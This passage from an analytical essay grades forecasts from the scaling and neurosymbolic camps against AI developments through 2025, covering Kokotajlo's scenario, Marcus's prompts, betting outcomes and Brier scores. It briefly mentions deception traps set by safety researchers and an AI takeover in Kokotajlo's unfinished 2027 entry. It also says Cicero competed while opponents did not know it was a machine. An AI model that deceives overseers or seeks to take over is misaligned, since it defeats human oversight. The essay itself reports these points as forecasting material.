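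Marcus accepts part of this reply. In 2025 he wrote that adding a code interpreter to a language model might not lead to AGI, that AI needed much closer integration, and that nobody had a proper way to build symbolic models of a situation as it arose. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a robot that comes closer to his design. Researchers at Tufts University combined neural networks for perception with a symbolic planner and tested the robot on a version of the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, it succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, a version it had never seen, it succeeded 78% of the time, and the neural systems never succeeded. The robot was built only for this kind of task.

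Code interpreters give Marcus a better argument than print.ts does. If a model writes a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, the program might keep a list of the rings on each peg and update it after every move. This list is an explicit record of a changing situation, much like the bookshelf in Marcus's example. The network creates the record, but the symbolic program keeps it accurate over hundreds of moves.

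Sutton's objection to hybrids does not apply when a model writes a Python program to solve a puzzle with rings and pegs. He told Scientific American that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", but the model writes the program itself, and the Python interpreter contains no knowledge about rings or pegs.

### The systems under strict and broad definitions

None of these systems came from Hawkins's theory of the cortex or from scanning a brain, so the classification mainly concerns the symbolic version of the new-paradigm premise. The table uses four definitions:

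- Strict scaling: the ability comes from a larger network of the same design that learns by predicting more text.
- Broad scaling: developers may also add existing training methods and ordinary software, as long as the network works out most of the solution.
- Strict new paradigm: a symbolic component uses structured knowledge or an explicit model of the situation to work out a substantial part of the solution.
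- Broad new paradigm: explicit rules or code contribute to the result in any way, including during training.

| System | Strict scaling | Broad scaling | Strict new paradigm | Broad new paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | No | Yes | No | Yes, through the checking program |
| Model with a code interpreter | No | Yes | Sometimes, depending on the program it writes | Yes |
| Coding agent in a harness | No | Yes | Sometimes through code it writes, but not through the harness | Yes |
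| AlphaGeometry | No | No | Yes, within geometry | Yes |
| AlphaProof | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Cicero | No | No | Yes, within one game | Yes |

AlphaProof is the hardest to classify as scaling or a new paradigm. Its network learned which steps to try, which fits Sutton's preference for search and learning, but the search depends on a symbolic system that rejects every invalid step.

No system in the table meets the strict definition of scaling. This counts against the view that scaling is all you need, which Belle and Marcus reject in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. Every system meets the broad definition of a new paradigm, but so would a chatbot with a list of banned words. The definitions in the two middle columns separate the systems roughly into general-purpose products and specialised ones.

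### Who described the mechanism in advance

It is fairer to judge each camp by whether one of its members described the mechanism before 2022 than by a definition chosen afterward. The description should be detailed enough to distinguish the mechanism from what the other camp was proposing.

The scaling camp anticipated reasoning models better than the new-paradigm camp did. Brown and colleagues had suggested adding reinforcement learning, and Kokotajlo came much closer by combining it with models that run longer before they answer. He did not foresee the use of mathematics and code as training material, and he expected a more complicated system than R1. Their record supports scaling with ordinary improvements, not the strong scaling hypothesis. In the new-paradigm camp, Russell had listed the ability to allocate computing time but did not say how to achieve it.

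Coding agents also resemble Kokotajlo's bureaucracies, which make many calls to a language model, more than they resemble anything in Marcus's 2020 plan. That plan did not use a word predictor to direct the work.

Neither camp clearly described a model using a code interpreter. In 2018 Marcus proposed neural networks for perception and symbolic systems for inference, whereas a model with an interpreter plans the solution and writes the symbolic program itself. Chollet came closer with program synthesis, although he expected a small purpose-built language and models instead wrote ordinary Python, as OpenAI's Codex already did in 2021. Chollet and the new-paradigm camp deserve partial credit.

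That camp did better with the specialised systems. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof join networks to explicit search and reasoning, the approach Marcus had argued for. He had AlphaGo as a precedent, but the scaling camp was also extrapolating from existing models. Kokotajlo had picked the right game for Meta's Cicero, Diplomacy, but he expected success three years later than it came, and from a large system trained as a whole. Marcus's general description of a hybrid fits Cicero rather better.

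In 2020 Marcus was already applying the word "hybrid" to Google Search and OpenAI's Rubik's cube system, so he did not stretch its meaning after the fact. But if those systems counted, his broadest prediction, that useful AI would combine neural networks with symbolic code, was already true when he made it, and he deserves little credit for its being true in 2025. Supporters of scaling likewise deserve little credit if they count any system containing a large network as a success for scaling.

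## How the two premises fared against events through 2025

Through 2025, the scaling premise did better than its rival on claims about method that came with dates. Developers produced chatbots, reasoning models and agents by further training large pretrained networks, roughly as Kokotajlo had described. Many of the failures Marcus had pointed to disappeared in the process, but the systems remained unreliable, which was his larger point. The comparison is lopsided because most of the claims with dates come from one author on one side.

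### Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024

In February 2025 a user of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, graded the first three years of Kokotajlo's scenario in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). The user turned the text into 35 predictions and scored each one 0 if clearly wrong, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if clearly right. A separate scale rated difficulty from 1, for things people already generally knew, to 5, for prescient claims with no trend behind them. The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick web search.

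| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Total | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The post gives totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which are addition errors, and a mean of 1.43. The yearly rows add up to 47 points over 35 predictions, a mean of 1.34. The grader changed several scores after showing a draft to others, so the published mean may come from a different version of the scores. Either mean is high for a story that Kokotajlo expected to diverge quickly from reality. Arb, a research group, had used the same scale to grade predictions by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82, but he was looking 36 years ahead on average.

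Three of Kokotajlo's predictions impressed the grader most: that revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so, that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, and that the largest training run by then would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. A commenter supported the last figure by citing Grok-2, which xAI trained in 2024 using about 3 × 10^25 operations. The claim about model size is less secure. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the scenario with Kokotajlo, who agreed when Collier told him that companies had trained some bigger models in 2024.

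The scenario's worst misses were about hype, chip supply and politics rather than the models themselves. Kokotajlo predicted that the hype would fade in 2024 and that the chip shortage would ease as new factories opened. The grader counted seven new chip factories between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, well before the scenario's chip battle of 2024, and that the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen.

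The total is a poor measure of the scaling premise because so many of the 35 predictions concern money, chips and politics. The grader's impression was that specific technical claims did better than claims about society, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated what AI would be able to do. The clearest example of this underestimate is probably the notes that models write to themselves. In Kokotajlo's scenario, these tended to drift into gibberish in 2024, but o1 was using them well by September of that year.

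### Kokotajlo's chapter for 2025

The LessWrong post stopped at 2024, so the scores below apply its 0-to-2 scale to the main claims in the 2025 chapter.

| Claim for 2025 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | Cicero played at a strong human level in 2022 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning turns pretrained models into agents | Developers trained agents this way | 2 |
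| The training ground is Diplomacy, played against large numbers of people | Developers used problems in mathematics, coding and web research | 0 |
| Developers care more about running models longer than about making them bigger | Reasoning models spread, and the largest training runs probably stopped growing after February | 2 |
| Developers work out how to make agents generalise and keep learning in use | Agents generalised better, but learning in use remained a hope | 1 |
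| Safety researchers set traps to detect deception, with confusing results | They did so often, and people argued about what the results meant | 2 |
| An AI turns out to have written most of at least one popular LessWrong post | Neither Kokotajlo nor Collier could recall one | 0 |
| Pretraining a giant model takes a tenth of the compute it took in 2020 | The saving was probably much larger | 1 |

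The mean is about 1.1, the same as for 2024, but it depends heavily on how one divides the text into claims. For example, counting the million gamers who flock to the Diplomacy website as a separate claim would lower it. The chapter also describes AIs as too weak to have useful ideas about AI safety, except by luck, but that description is too vague to score.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had expected developers to merge language models with game-playing systems trained by reinforcement learning. Developers did combine reinforcement learning with language models, but without the games. He called his choice of Diplomacy "totally wrong" and thought Cicero had partly cheated, because it could compete only while its opponents did not know they were playing a machine.

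He gave himself too much credit on one point when he told Collier that he had predicted agents for 2025 that could browse the internet and run for long periods. *What 2026 looks like* places assistants that can do serious economic work in 2026, and the only working agent it describes in 2025 plays a board game. Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025, so useful agents arrived somewhat sooner than he had predicted.

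The row about bigger models depends on an estimate from Kokotajlo's own organisation. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* says that probably no leading company ran a substantially larger training run in 2025 than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. Companies keep these figures secret, so the estimate is very uncertain. Total compute still grew roughly as fast as the project had expected, but developers seem to have put less of the increase into single, larger training runs.

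Kokotajlo's tenfold saving in pretraining costs over five years works out to an efficiency gain of about 58% a year. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quoted Astral Codex Ten's later review of Cotra's forecast, which put the actual rate of algorithmic progress at 200% a year and her assumption at 30%. At 200% a year, efficiency triples annually and grows by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years. Cotra's rate would give a factor of only 3.7. Kokotajlo was closer, but still too low by a factor of about 24. Such estimates are rough, but an error this large would be hard to explain by measurement alone.

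Kokotajlo's technical errors were therefore mostly underestimates. He predicted too little progress on notes-to-self, agents and efficiency, and his forecast for Diplomacy was three years too late. If deep learning had lacked something essential, a scenario built on it should have predicted too much progress too soon.

### Marcus's prompts on later models

Marcus gave few dates, but he published the exact prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had failed, so anyone could try them again. In June 2022 Scott Alexander tried a selection of them on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The newer model got between five and seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the grading is. Alexander gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed.

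GPT-2 counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one each, and the newer model counted four. The newer model also placed the clothes at the dry cleaner's. It still had the lawyer decide to wear a bathing suit to court, but it now added that this would not normally be appropriate, which earned half a point. In another of Marcus's prompts, the speaker left some keys in a pub and went home, and the model said the keys were in a purse. It answered correctly once Alexander rewrote the prompt as a plain question. Alexander also tried a similar example of his own each time, to check that OpenAI had not simply trained the model on Marcus's examples.

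Alexander's test overstates the newer model's improvement because he reran only the tests that the original GPT-3 had failed. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests of the original model. A model that succeeds nearly half the time and answers with some randomness would pass some of its failed tests on a second attempt without having improved. A fairer comparison would also rerun the successes and count how many the newer model fails.

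Alexander credited the improvement to size, but size was not the only change. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes a reply in which Marcus calls the newer system InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. The result therefore fits scaling with ordinary improvements better than it fits scale alone.

Marcus conceded in the same reply that the chance of a correct answer on a given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He saw no reason to think the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models, had gone away. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4, provided it had much the same design and more data. Alexander turned the bet down because he also expected them to find such failures.

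Newer models kept succeeding at tasks that earlier ones had failed. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered the prompts Alexander had used. Marcus later complained of errors in tables he had asked a model to make. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a critic gave similar requests to o1, which listed all 50 American states with their population densities and the number of vowels in each name. GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, had left out several states. The critic agreed with Marcus that agents were not yet working well.

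By then the earliest prompts had been public for years, and a company could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Marcus's answer to all such reruns is that success on a known example is little evidence of general ability. He is right, but a handful of failures is equally weak evidence that the ability is missing. In 2020 he had written that systems without explicit models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". On questions like the ones he chose then, they stopped resembling it. He can still argue that they fail in the same way on harder questions, but that is a weaker claim than his original one.

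Chollet's puzzles are a better test, because he kept some of them private. Reasoning models came close to the maximum score on the original set, which weakens the new-paradigm case more than the dry cleaner example does, because Chollet designed the puzzles to resist the kind of training on similar examples that Marcus suspects.

Marcus's record looks best on hallucination, since language models still presented false statements as fact at the end of 2025. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, Marcus wrote that his main claim in 2022 had been that pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations or reasoning, and that this still seemed true. A reader replied with one of Marcus's old GPT-2 examples, in which everyone in Springfield loves Susan and Peter lives in Springfield. A current model drew the right conclusion and set out the logic in symbols. The reader offered no similar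 counterexample on hallucination. Marcus's claim about reasoning holds up to some extent because it concerned only pure scaling, and developers got much of the improvement from reinforcement learning rather than from more text.

### Alexander's bet on image generation

Alexander also bet money on his view. In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw everything a prompt mentioned but often combined the parts wrongly. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor thought this happened because DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly fixing the problem would be as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander thought a slightly better language model would fix most of it. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that judged some of the later attempts, summed up his position as a belief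 in bigger "but not fundamentally different" models.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms. The two men bet $100 on five image prompts, including the fox and a library scene in stained glass, where a raven carrying a key in its beak perches on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten images for three of the five prompts.

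The best models managed none of the prompts in June 2022, one that September and two in January 2024. By Alexander's count, one model managed three in December 2024. On the final day of the bet, ChatGPT 4o got all five right at the first attempt. Branwen, the agreed judge, ruled that Alexander had won. Branwen was not an ideal judge because he is a leading advocate of scaling, but Marcus also accepted the result.

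Progress was slower than many enthusiasts expected. Alexander declared after three months that he had won his bet, but Surge's labellers overruled him. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters together gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge during 2023, but none did.

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but not that AI had mastered the composition of images. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that the model could not get every detail right at once when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key.

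Marcus suspected that companies had trained on the published prompts. One reader at Astral Codex Ten tested this by changing the details of two examples that Marcus had complained about in 2022. ChatGPT correctly drew a purple sphere on a red block on a blue block, and a horse riding a cowboy. It made many errors when asked to draw a woman writing left-handed beside a watch showing 3:20. Memorised prompts cannot easily explain the successes, and the failures involve either more details or things that pictures rarely show.

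Vitor was therefore wrong about what the five prompts required. Models came to rarely make the kind of mistake the prompts were meant to expose in simple scenes, though they still made it in crowded ones. The bet is weaker evidence for scaling, because its terms allowed any method, and a model with a new design could have won as easily as a larger one.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Apple, presented the most widely discussed evidence against reasoning models in 2025. The team tested models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, and gradually increased the size of each. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near a rival agent unless their own agent is there. The team ran each puzzle 25 times at each size and let the models write up to 64,000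 tokens.

On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made almost no difference.

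A small, steady error rate could produce much of this collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish the 31 moves for five rings about 73% of the time, the 255 moves for eight rings about 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten rings almost never. But a steady rate doesn't explain everything the team saw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten rings and fewer than 50 with twelve. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

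The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, and The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had called the paper a joke filled with errors. But one of its objections was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. The revised version of Apple's paper leaves those sizes out.

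Lawsen also argued that the models could work out how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and failed only to write out thousands of moves. In a few trials, the models wrote correct programs for solving it with 15 rings. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the length of the solution could not explain the failures, because with eight rings the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. They had ruled out tools because they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a long series of steps itself.

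*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the two explanations against each other. The team asked Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. The model still began to fail at around eight rings, so the length of the answers was not the whole problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved the same rings back and forth endlessly. But when the team used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The hard cases were four and five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

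By November, researchers had found a way around the Tower of Hanoi failures. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the puzzle with 20 rings, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It gives each move to a separate call to a language model, repeats the call until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes, and discards any response that shows signs of being unreliable. Voting works here because the model usually gets each easy decision right, so correct answers outvote the occasional errors.

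Apple's results support Marcus's view that a network working alone cannot be trusted to follow a rule indefinitely, even a rule it can state. They give less support to his proposed solution. The remedies were to have the same model write a program or vote on each move, and neither needed a store of common-sense knowledge or a new kind of architecture.

### The routes that Hawkins, Hanson and Russell expected

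The leading systems of 2025 were large pretrained networks that were trained further and run inside a software harness. None followed Hawkins's theory or copied a brain, which counts against each author in a different way.

Hawkins's 20-year forecast depended on researchers adopting his ideas, which they mostly did not do, so it went untested. But events did undermine his belief that a system had to work like the cortex to achieve much. A loose reading of his theory has held up somewhat better. He counted a program following links on the internet as a kind of movement, and by 2025 developers were training agents on web research, in which a model acts and then receives new input as a result.

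Hanson expected emulations within about a century, so their absence after nine years is consistent with his forecast. His claim that they would arrive before human-level software looks less plausible, because by 2025 software had improved greatly at language, mathematics and programming, while nobody was close to running a human brain on a computer.

Russell named abilities more than a design, and his list has the most mixed record. He thought machines would need a conceptual breakthrough to get knowledge from reading, and pretraining largely supplied it. Coding agents break a large request into steps that no programmer specified, which is at least part of what he meant by inventing higher-level actions. Reasoning models adjust how long they think, but Apple found that they cut back just as a puzzle becomes too hard, which suggests that they do it badly. The systems of 2025 showed the least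 progress on his remaining item, the gradual accumulation of new concepts and theories. A defender of Russell could call reinforcement learning on checkable problems the missing breakthrough, though researchers already had all of its main ingredients when he wrote.

### Why the comparison favours Kokotajlo

People remember Kokotajlo's scenario because it did well. OpenAI hired him a year after he published it, and Astral Codex Ten cited its success when introducing the sequel, writing "He got it all right" before giving the exceptions. If 20 people had written such scenarios in 2021, each with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. There were probably far fewer than 20 comparably detailed scenarios, so pure luck is a less likely explanation. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

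Most of the people who graded him were also friendly to him. Alexander helped write the sequel, *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote it, did not check every prediction, but his comments led the LessWrong grader to change several scores. Nobody graded the same list independently. The closest substitute was a trial in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* that used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, as a grader. Its correctness scores differed from the human grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 2. The model had no web search, so two careful people would probably disagree less.

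The premise that AI needs a new paradigm produced far fewer predictions that could be checked by the end of 2025. The periods Hanson and Russell gave, a century and the lifetime of Russell's children, are far from over. Marcus predicted in 2020 that within a few years many people would wonder why deep learning had tried to manage largely without symbols, and in 2025 he was still trying to persuade them. His firmest dated prediction, in his reply to Alexander, is that failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but he made it in 2025, too late to count here.

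Scaling forecasts that failed have attracted less attention than Kokotajlo's. When Vitor took Alexander's bet, he said Alexander had suggested in 2020 that models like GPT-3 would reach 100 trillion parameters by about 2022, more than 500 times GPT-3's size. No company came close, and a fair score for the scaling side would have to include such misses.

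## How confidently each side wrote

A failed forecast should count more against a writer who sounded sure of it. Some writers in this dispute were confident in a premise, while others were confident about when advanced AI would arrive or about the events along the way. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a writer gives scaling an 80% chance of being enough, a date a 50% chance of being roughly right if scaling is enough, and a detailed story a 10% chance of holding up if the premise and date are both right. That writer is fairly sure of the premise, but the chance of getting all three right is only 4%.

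### Confidence in the premise

Branwen sounded surer than anyone else on the scaling side. *The Scaling Hypothesis* contains the line "all honor to the fanatics, shame and humiliation to the critics!" A long passage imitates "the voice of authority", a respectable expert who never gives a number that could turn out wrong. Branwen asked people who saw almost no chance of AGI in the next few decades what specific task or number would change their minds.

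Branwen was much less sure of the theory. Under the heading "Reasons for doubt", the same essay compares the argument for pretraining to "a magic trick" and to algorithms that solve AI on paper but need a computer bigger than the universe. One doubt is the new-paradigm premise itself, since abstraction might need "an entirely different architecture". Branwen set these doubts aside because GPT-3 had worked, not because anyone had answered them. Branwen had been highly sceptical of scaling in 2004, and wrote in 2020, "I was wrong and they were right".

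This was a reasonable way to become confident, but Branwen did not fully meet the standard set for the critics. In the essay, Branwen implies that a bend in the scaling curves would count against the premise, but does not say how large the bend would have to be or how soon it would have to appear.

Marcus used equally strong language in his 2020 paper. He saw "no hope of achieving robust intelligence" without deep understanding, by which he meant the ability to look at any scenario and work out who did what, where, when, why and how. That claim alone doesn't rule out scaling, because a large enough network might acquire this ability. He came closer to ruling it out when he predicted that systems without explicit models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Yet he opened the paper by granting that nobody quite knew what deep learning would evolve into.

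Marcus had been more tentative about the remedy two years earlier. He told Ford (2018), who interviewed 23 prominent people in AI for *Architects of Intelligence*, that deep learning was "not going to get us to AGI", but it was only his "best guess" that symbolic logic would be useful for common sense. He was open to somebody finding another way. He was more sure that something was missing than of what it was, and anyone scoring him should treat these as separate claims.

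Russell was also confident that AI needed new ideas, and told Ford that the breakthroughs still required "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". But he thought many of the building blocks already existed and that the field was "just waiting for a bit of inspiration". Hawkins was even more confident, because he believed he had found the missing idea and that people knew enough to build it. Yudkowsky was sure of a new method only in scenarios where AGI came late.

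Hardly anyone put a number on either premise. Christiano came closest in 2016, when he said the chance of building AGI without a qualitatively new idea was above 10%. His case for early safety work did not require a higher probability.

### Confidence in the dates

The dates do not divide neatly between the two sides.

| Writer | Premise | When AGI or something similar would arrive |
|---|---|---|
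| Kokotajlo | Scaling | Median of about 2029, as he later recalled it |
| Christiano | Scaling, as a planning assumption | 25% chance by 2040, as of early 2022 |
| Hawkins | New paradigm | Possibly within 20 years of 2019, if researchers adopted his ideas |
| Marcus | New paradigm | 2030 with great luck, more likely 2050, 2130 at worst |
| Russell | New paradigm | Probably within his children's lifetime |
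| Yudkowsky | New paradigm, unless AGI came soon | Probably before 2050 |
| Lee | Existing methods for his stories, breakthroughs for AGI | After 2041 |

If Christiano gave a 25% chance by 2040, his median must have been later, possibly close to the 2050 that Marcus thought more likely. Hawkins rejected the scaling premise but could still have expected intelligent machines sooner than either of them. Readers therefore could not reliably infer a writer's premise from the date alone.

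In his interview with Ford, Marcus called his range a confidence interval but didn't give a confidence level, and added that the figures "could of course be wrong". The range spanned 100 years, so it was unlikely to be wrong. In *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, a later published conversation, he still expected AGI eventually, "quite possibly before the end of this century". That was compatible with his earlier range but even less specific.

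Russell had a principled reason to avoid dates, because progress that depends on ideas nobody has had can't be predicted by extending a trend, whereas somebody who trusts scaling can look up the price of computation. When pressed, he told Ford that he expected AGI within his children's lifetime, then added that medicine might make that lifetime rather long. The new-paradigm side therefore gave few dates partly because of its premise, and not always to evade the question, though the lack of dates still protected it from being proved wrong soon.

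Most of the experts in the book were cautious about dates. Ford asked all 23 for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Five declined, and most of the other 18 would answer only anonymously. The two who went on the record were the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200.

Kokotajlo did not state his median date in the original text of *What 2026 looks like*. In a comment after ChatGPT came out, he wrote that it had been "something like 2029" when he wrote the story. Hindsight could have influenced his memory, though the story's pace is consistent with that date. He had meant the AI takeover in his unfinished 2027 entry to lead to a singularity, meaning runaway technological change, by about 2029. He wanted this on record because he thought many readers who expected such changes to be at least 20 years away had found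 his story plausible without noticing where it was heading.

### Confidence in the details

Kokotajlo gave more details than anyone else and was the most modest about them. He expected the world to "diverge quickly" from his story and wrote that the exercise had made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". Several events seemed implausible to him, but he kept them because he couldn't think of better ones.

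He also made corrections in public. The day after posting, he added that he had just learned the Chinese chatbot market was already worth $420 million a year. In another note, he wrote that the researcher Katja Grace thought he had exaggerated how many Americans would get their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit.

His warning was realistic. The LessWrong user who graded the story's first three years divided them into 35 predictions. If each had independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance of all 35 being right would have been 0.9^35, or about 2.5%, so an author could be confident in each prediction and still expect at least one to be wrong.

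Branwen was similarly confident that larger models would be better, but could not say at what. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calculates, to two decimal places, the loss of a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. On what such a model would be able to do, Branwen wrote "I don't know", and on whether anyone else knew, "Not that I know of." The essay also calls it unlikely that GPT-3 would set off an arms race between laboratories, so Branwen doubted that many organisations would build larger models.

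In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen made many specific predictions for the next two years but expected most things people imagined to take longer, "not for any good reasons". Projects would fail because a key employee left or a company's lawyers were slow. The essay also lists larger dangers, including a recession and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where advanced chips are made. Branwen thought an invasion would rule out forecasts of AGI by 2029. Few of the other texts spelled out the economic and political conditions behind their forecasts about method.

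In 2018 Marcus told Martin Ford that a driverless taxi able to travel between any two points in a place like Manhattan was "at least a decade away, and probably more". This prediction is more useful than his range for AGI, because a working service before 2028 would prove it wrong.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky exchanged odds while arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. They looked for something to bet on but could not find a clear disagreement about an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and that would also, in Christiano's words, "resolve before the end of days". They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

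Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at "at least 16%". They did not bet money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would receive one "bit" of credit, since he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had:

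16% / 8% = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit

If no AI did, Christiano would receive much less:

92% / 84% ≈ 1.10, and log₂ 1.10 ≈ 0.13 bits

Christiano first wrote that a win for Yudkowsky should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. He later moved this to a footnote, noting that neither of them had thought carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable for people not to change their minds much.

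Yudkowsky and Christiano had used slightly different deadlines. Yudkowsky wrote about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's Olympiad. Christiano explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that his version was more precise and was the one he had been predicting.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the conditions quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Commenters under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* first debated whether this met the bet's terms, then reported that the market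 had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result.

The bet is weak evidence about which premise was right. Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for proving theorems, and a symbolic hybrid could have won as easily as a language model. In 2024 one commenter already thought Yudkowsky was on track because a hybrid had beaten the average gold medallist on geometry problems.

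Winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a better test of how abruptly AI would improve, though still a weak one. Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more powerful very quickly, from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he had no trend in theorem proving to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in the field, so fast progress there could partly reflect new investment. The contest's difficulty also varies from year to year. Solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold, and an AI had four annual chances to get an easy set.

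Christiano acknowledged that losing would suggest his "error bars are too narrow". Yudkowsky had the better odds, but he still thought gold was less likely than not. Soon after the post appeared, one trader reported pushing a play-money market down from 58% to 40%, still far above either man's figure.

### What a confident mistake costs

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts given as probabilities. For a single yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

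Suppose one forecaster was 95% confident that the premise was wrong, another gave it a 60% chance of being right, and it turns out to be right. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody in this dispute stated them.

- 95% against: (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, or about 0.90
- 60% for: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

The first forecaster's penalty is more than five times as large. Because the error is squared, doubling the distance from the truth quadruples the penalty. If the premise were wrong, the first forecaster's penalty would be 0.0025 and the second's 0.36. The first forecaster can expect the smaller penalty only if the premise's true chance is below 32.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts of 5% and 60%.

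The odds from the Olympiad bet give Christiano a score of (0.08 − 1)², or about 0.85, and Yudkowsky a score of (0.16 − 1)², or about 0.71. A forecaster who had accepted the market price of 40% would have scored 0.36. Yudkowsky beat Christiano, but their scores were much closer to each other than to the market's. One question isn't enough to judge anyone's calibration, since events with an 8% chance sometimes happen.

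We can't fairly calculate such scores for the arguments about method, because both sides mostly used words instead of numerical probabilities. Read literally, Marcus's "no hope" means a probability of zero, which would earn the worst possible score of 1 if he was wrong, but he probably meant something weaker. Branwen's scorn for critics could likewise seem like near-certainty to a reader who skipped the reasons for doubt. Both writers sounded more confident than they might have been if asked to bet.

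### How the authors graded themselves

In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (February 2025), Marcus reviewed his 2022 essay on deep learning hitting a wall. He admitted that he had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, might work. He thought the essay had been "bang on" in most other respects, including the limits of pure scaling and the persistence of hallucinations.

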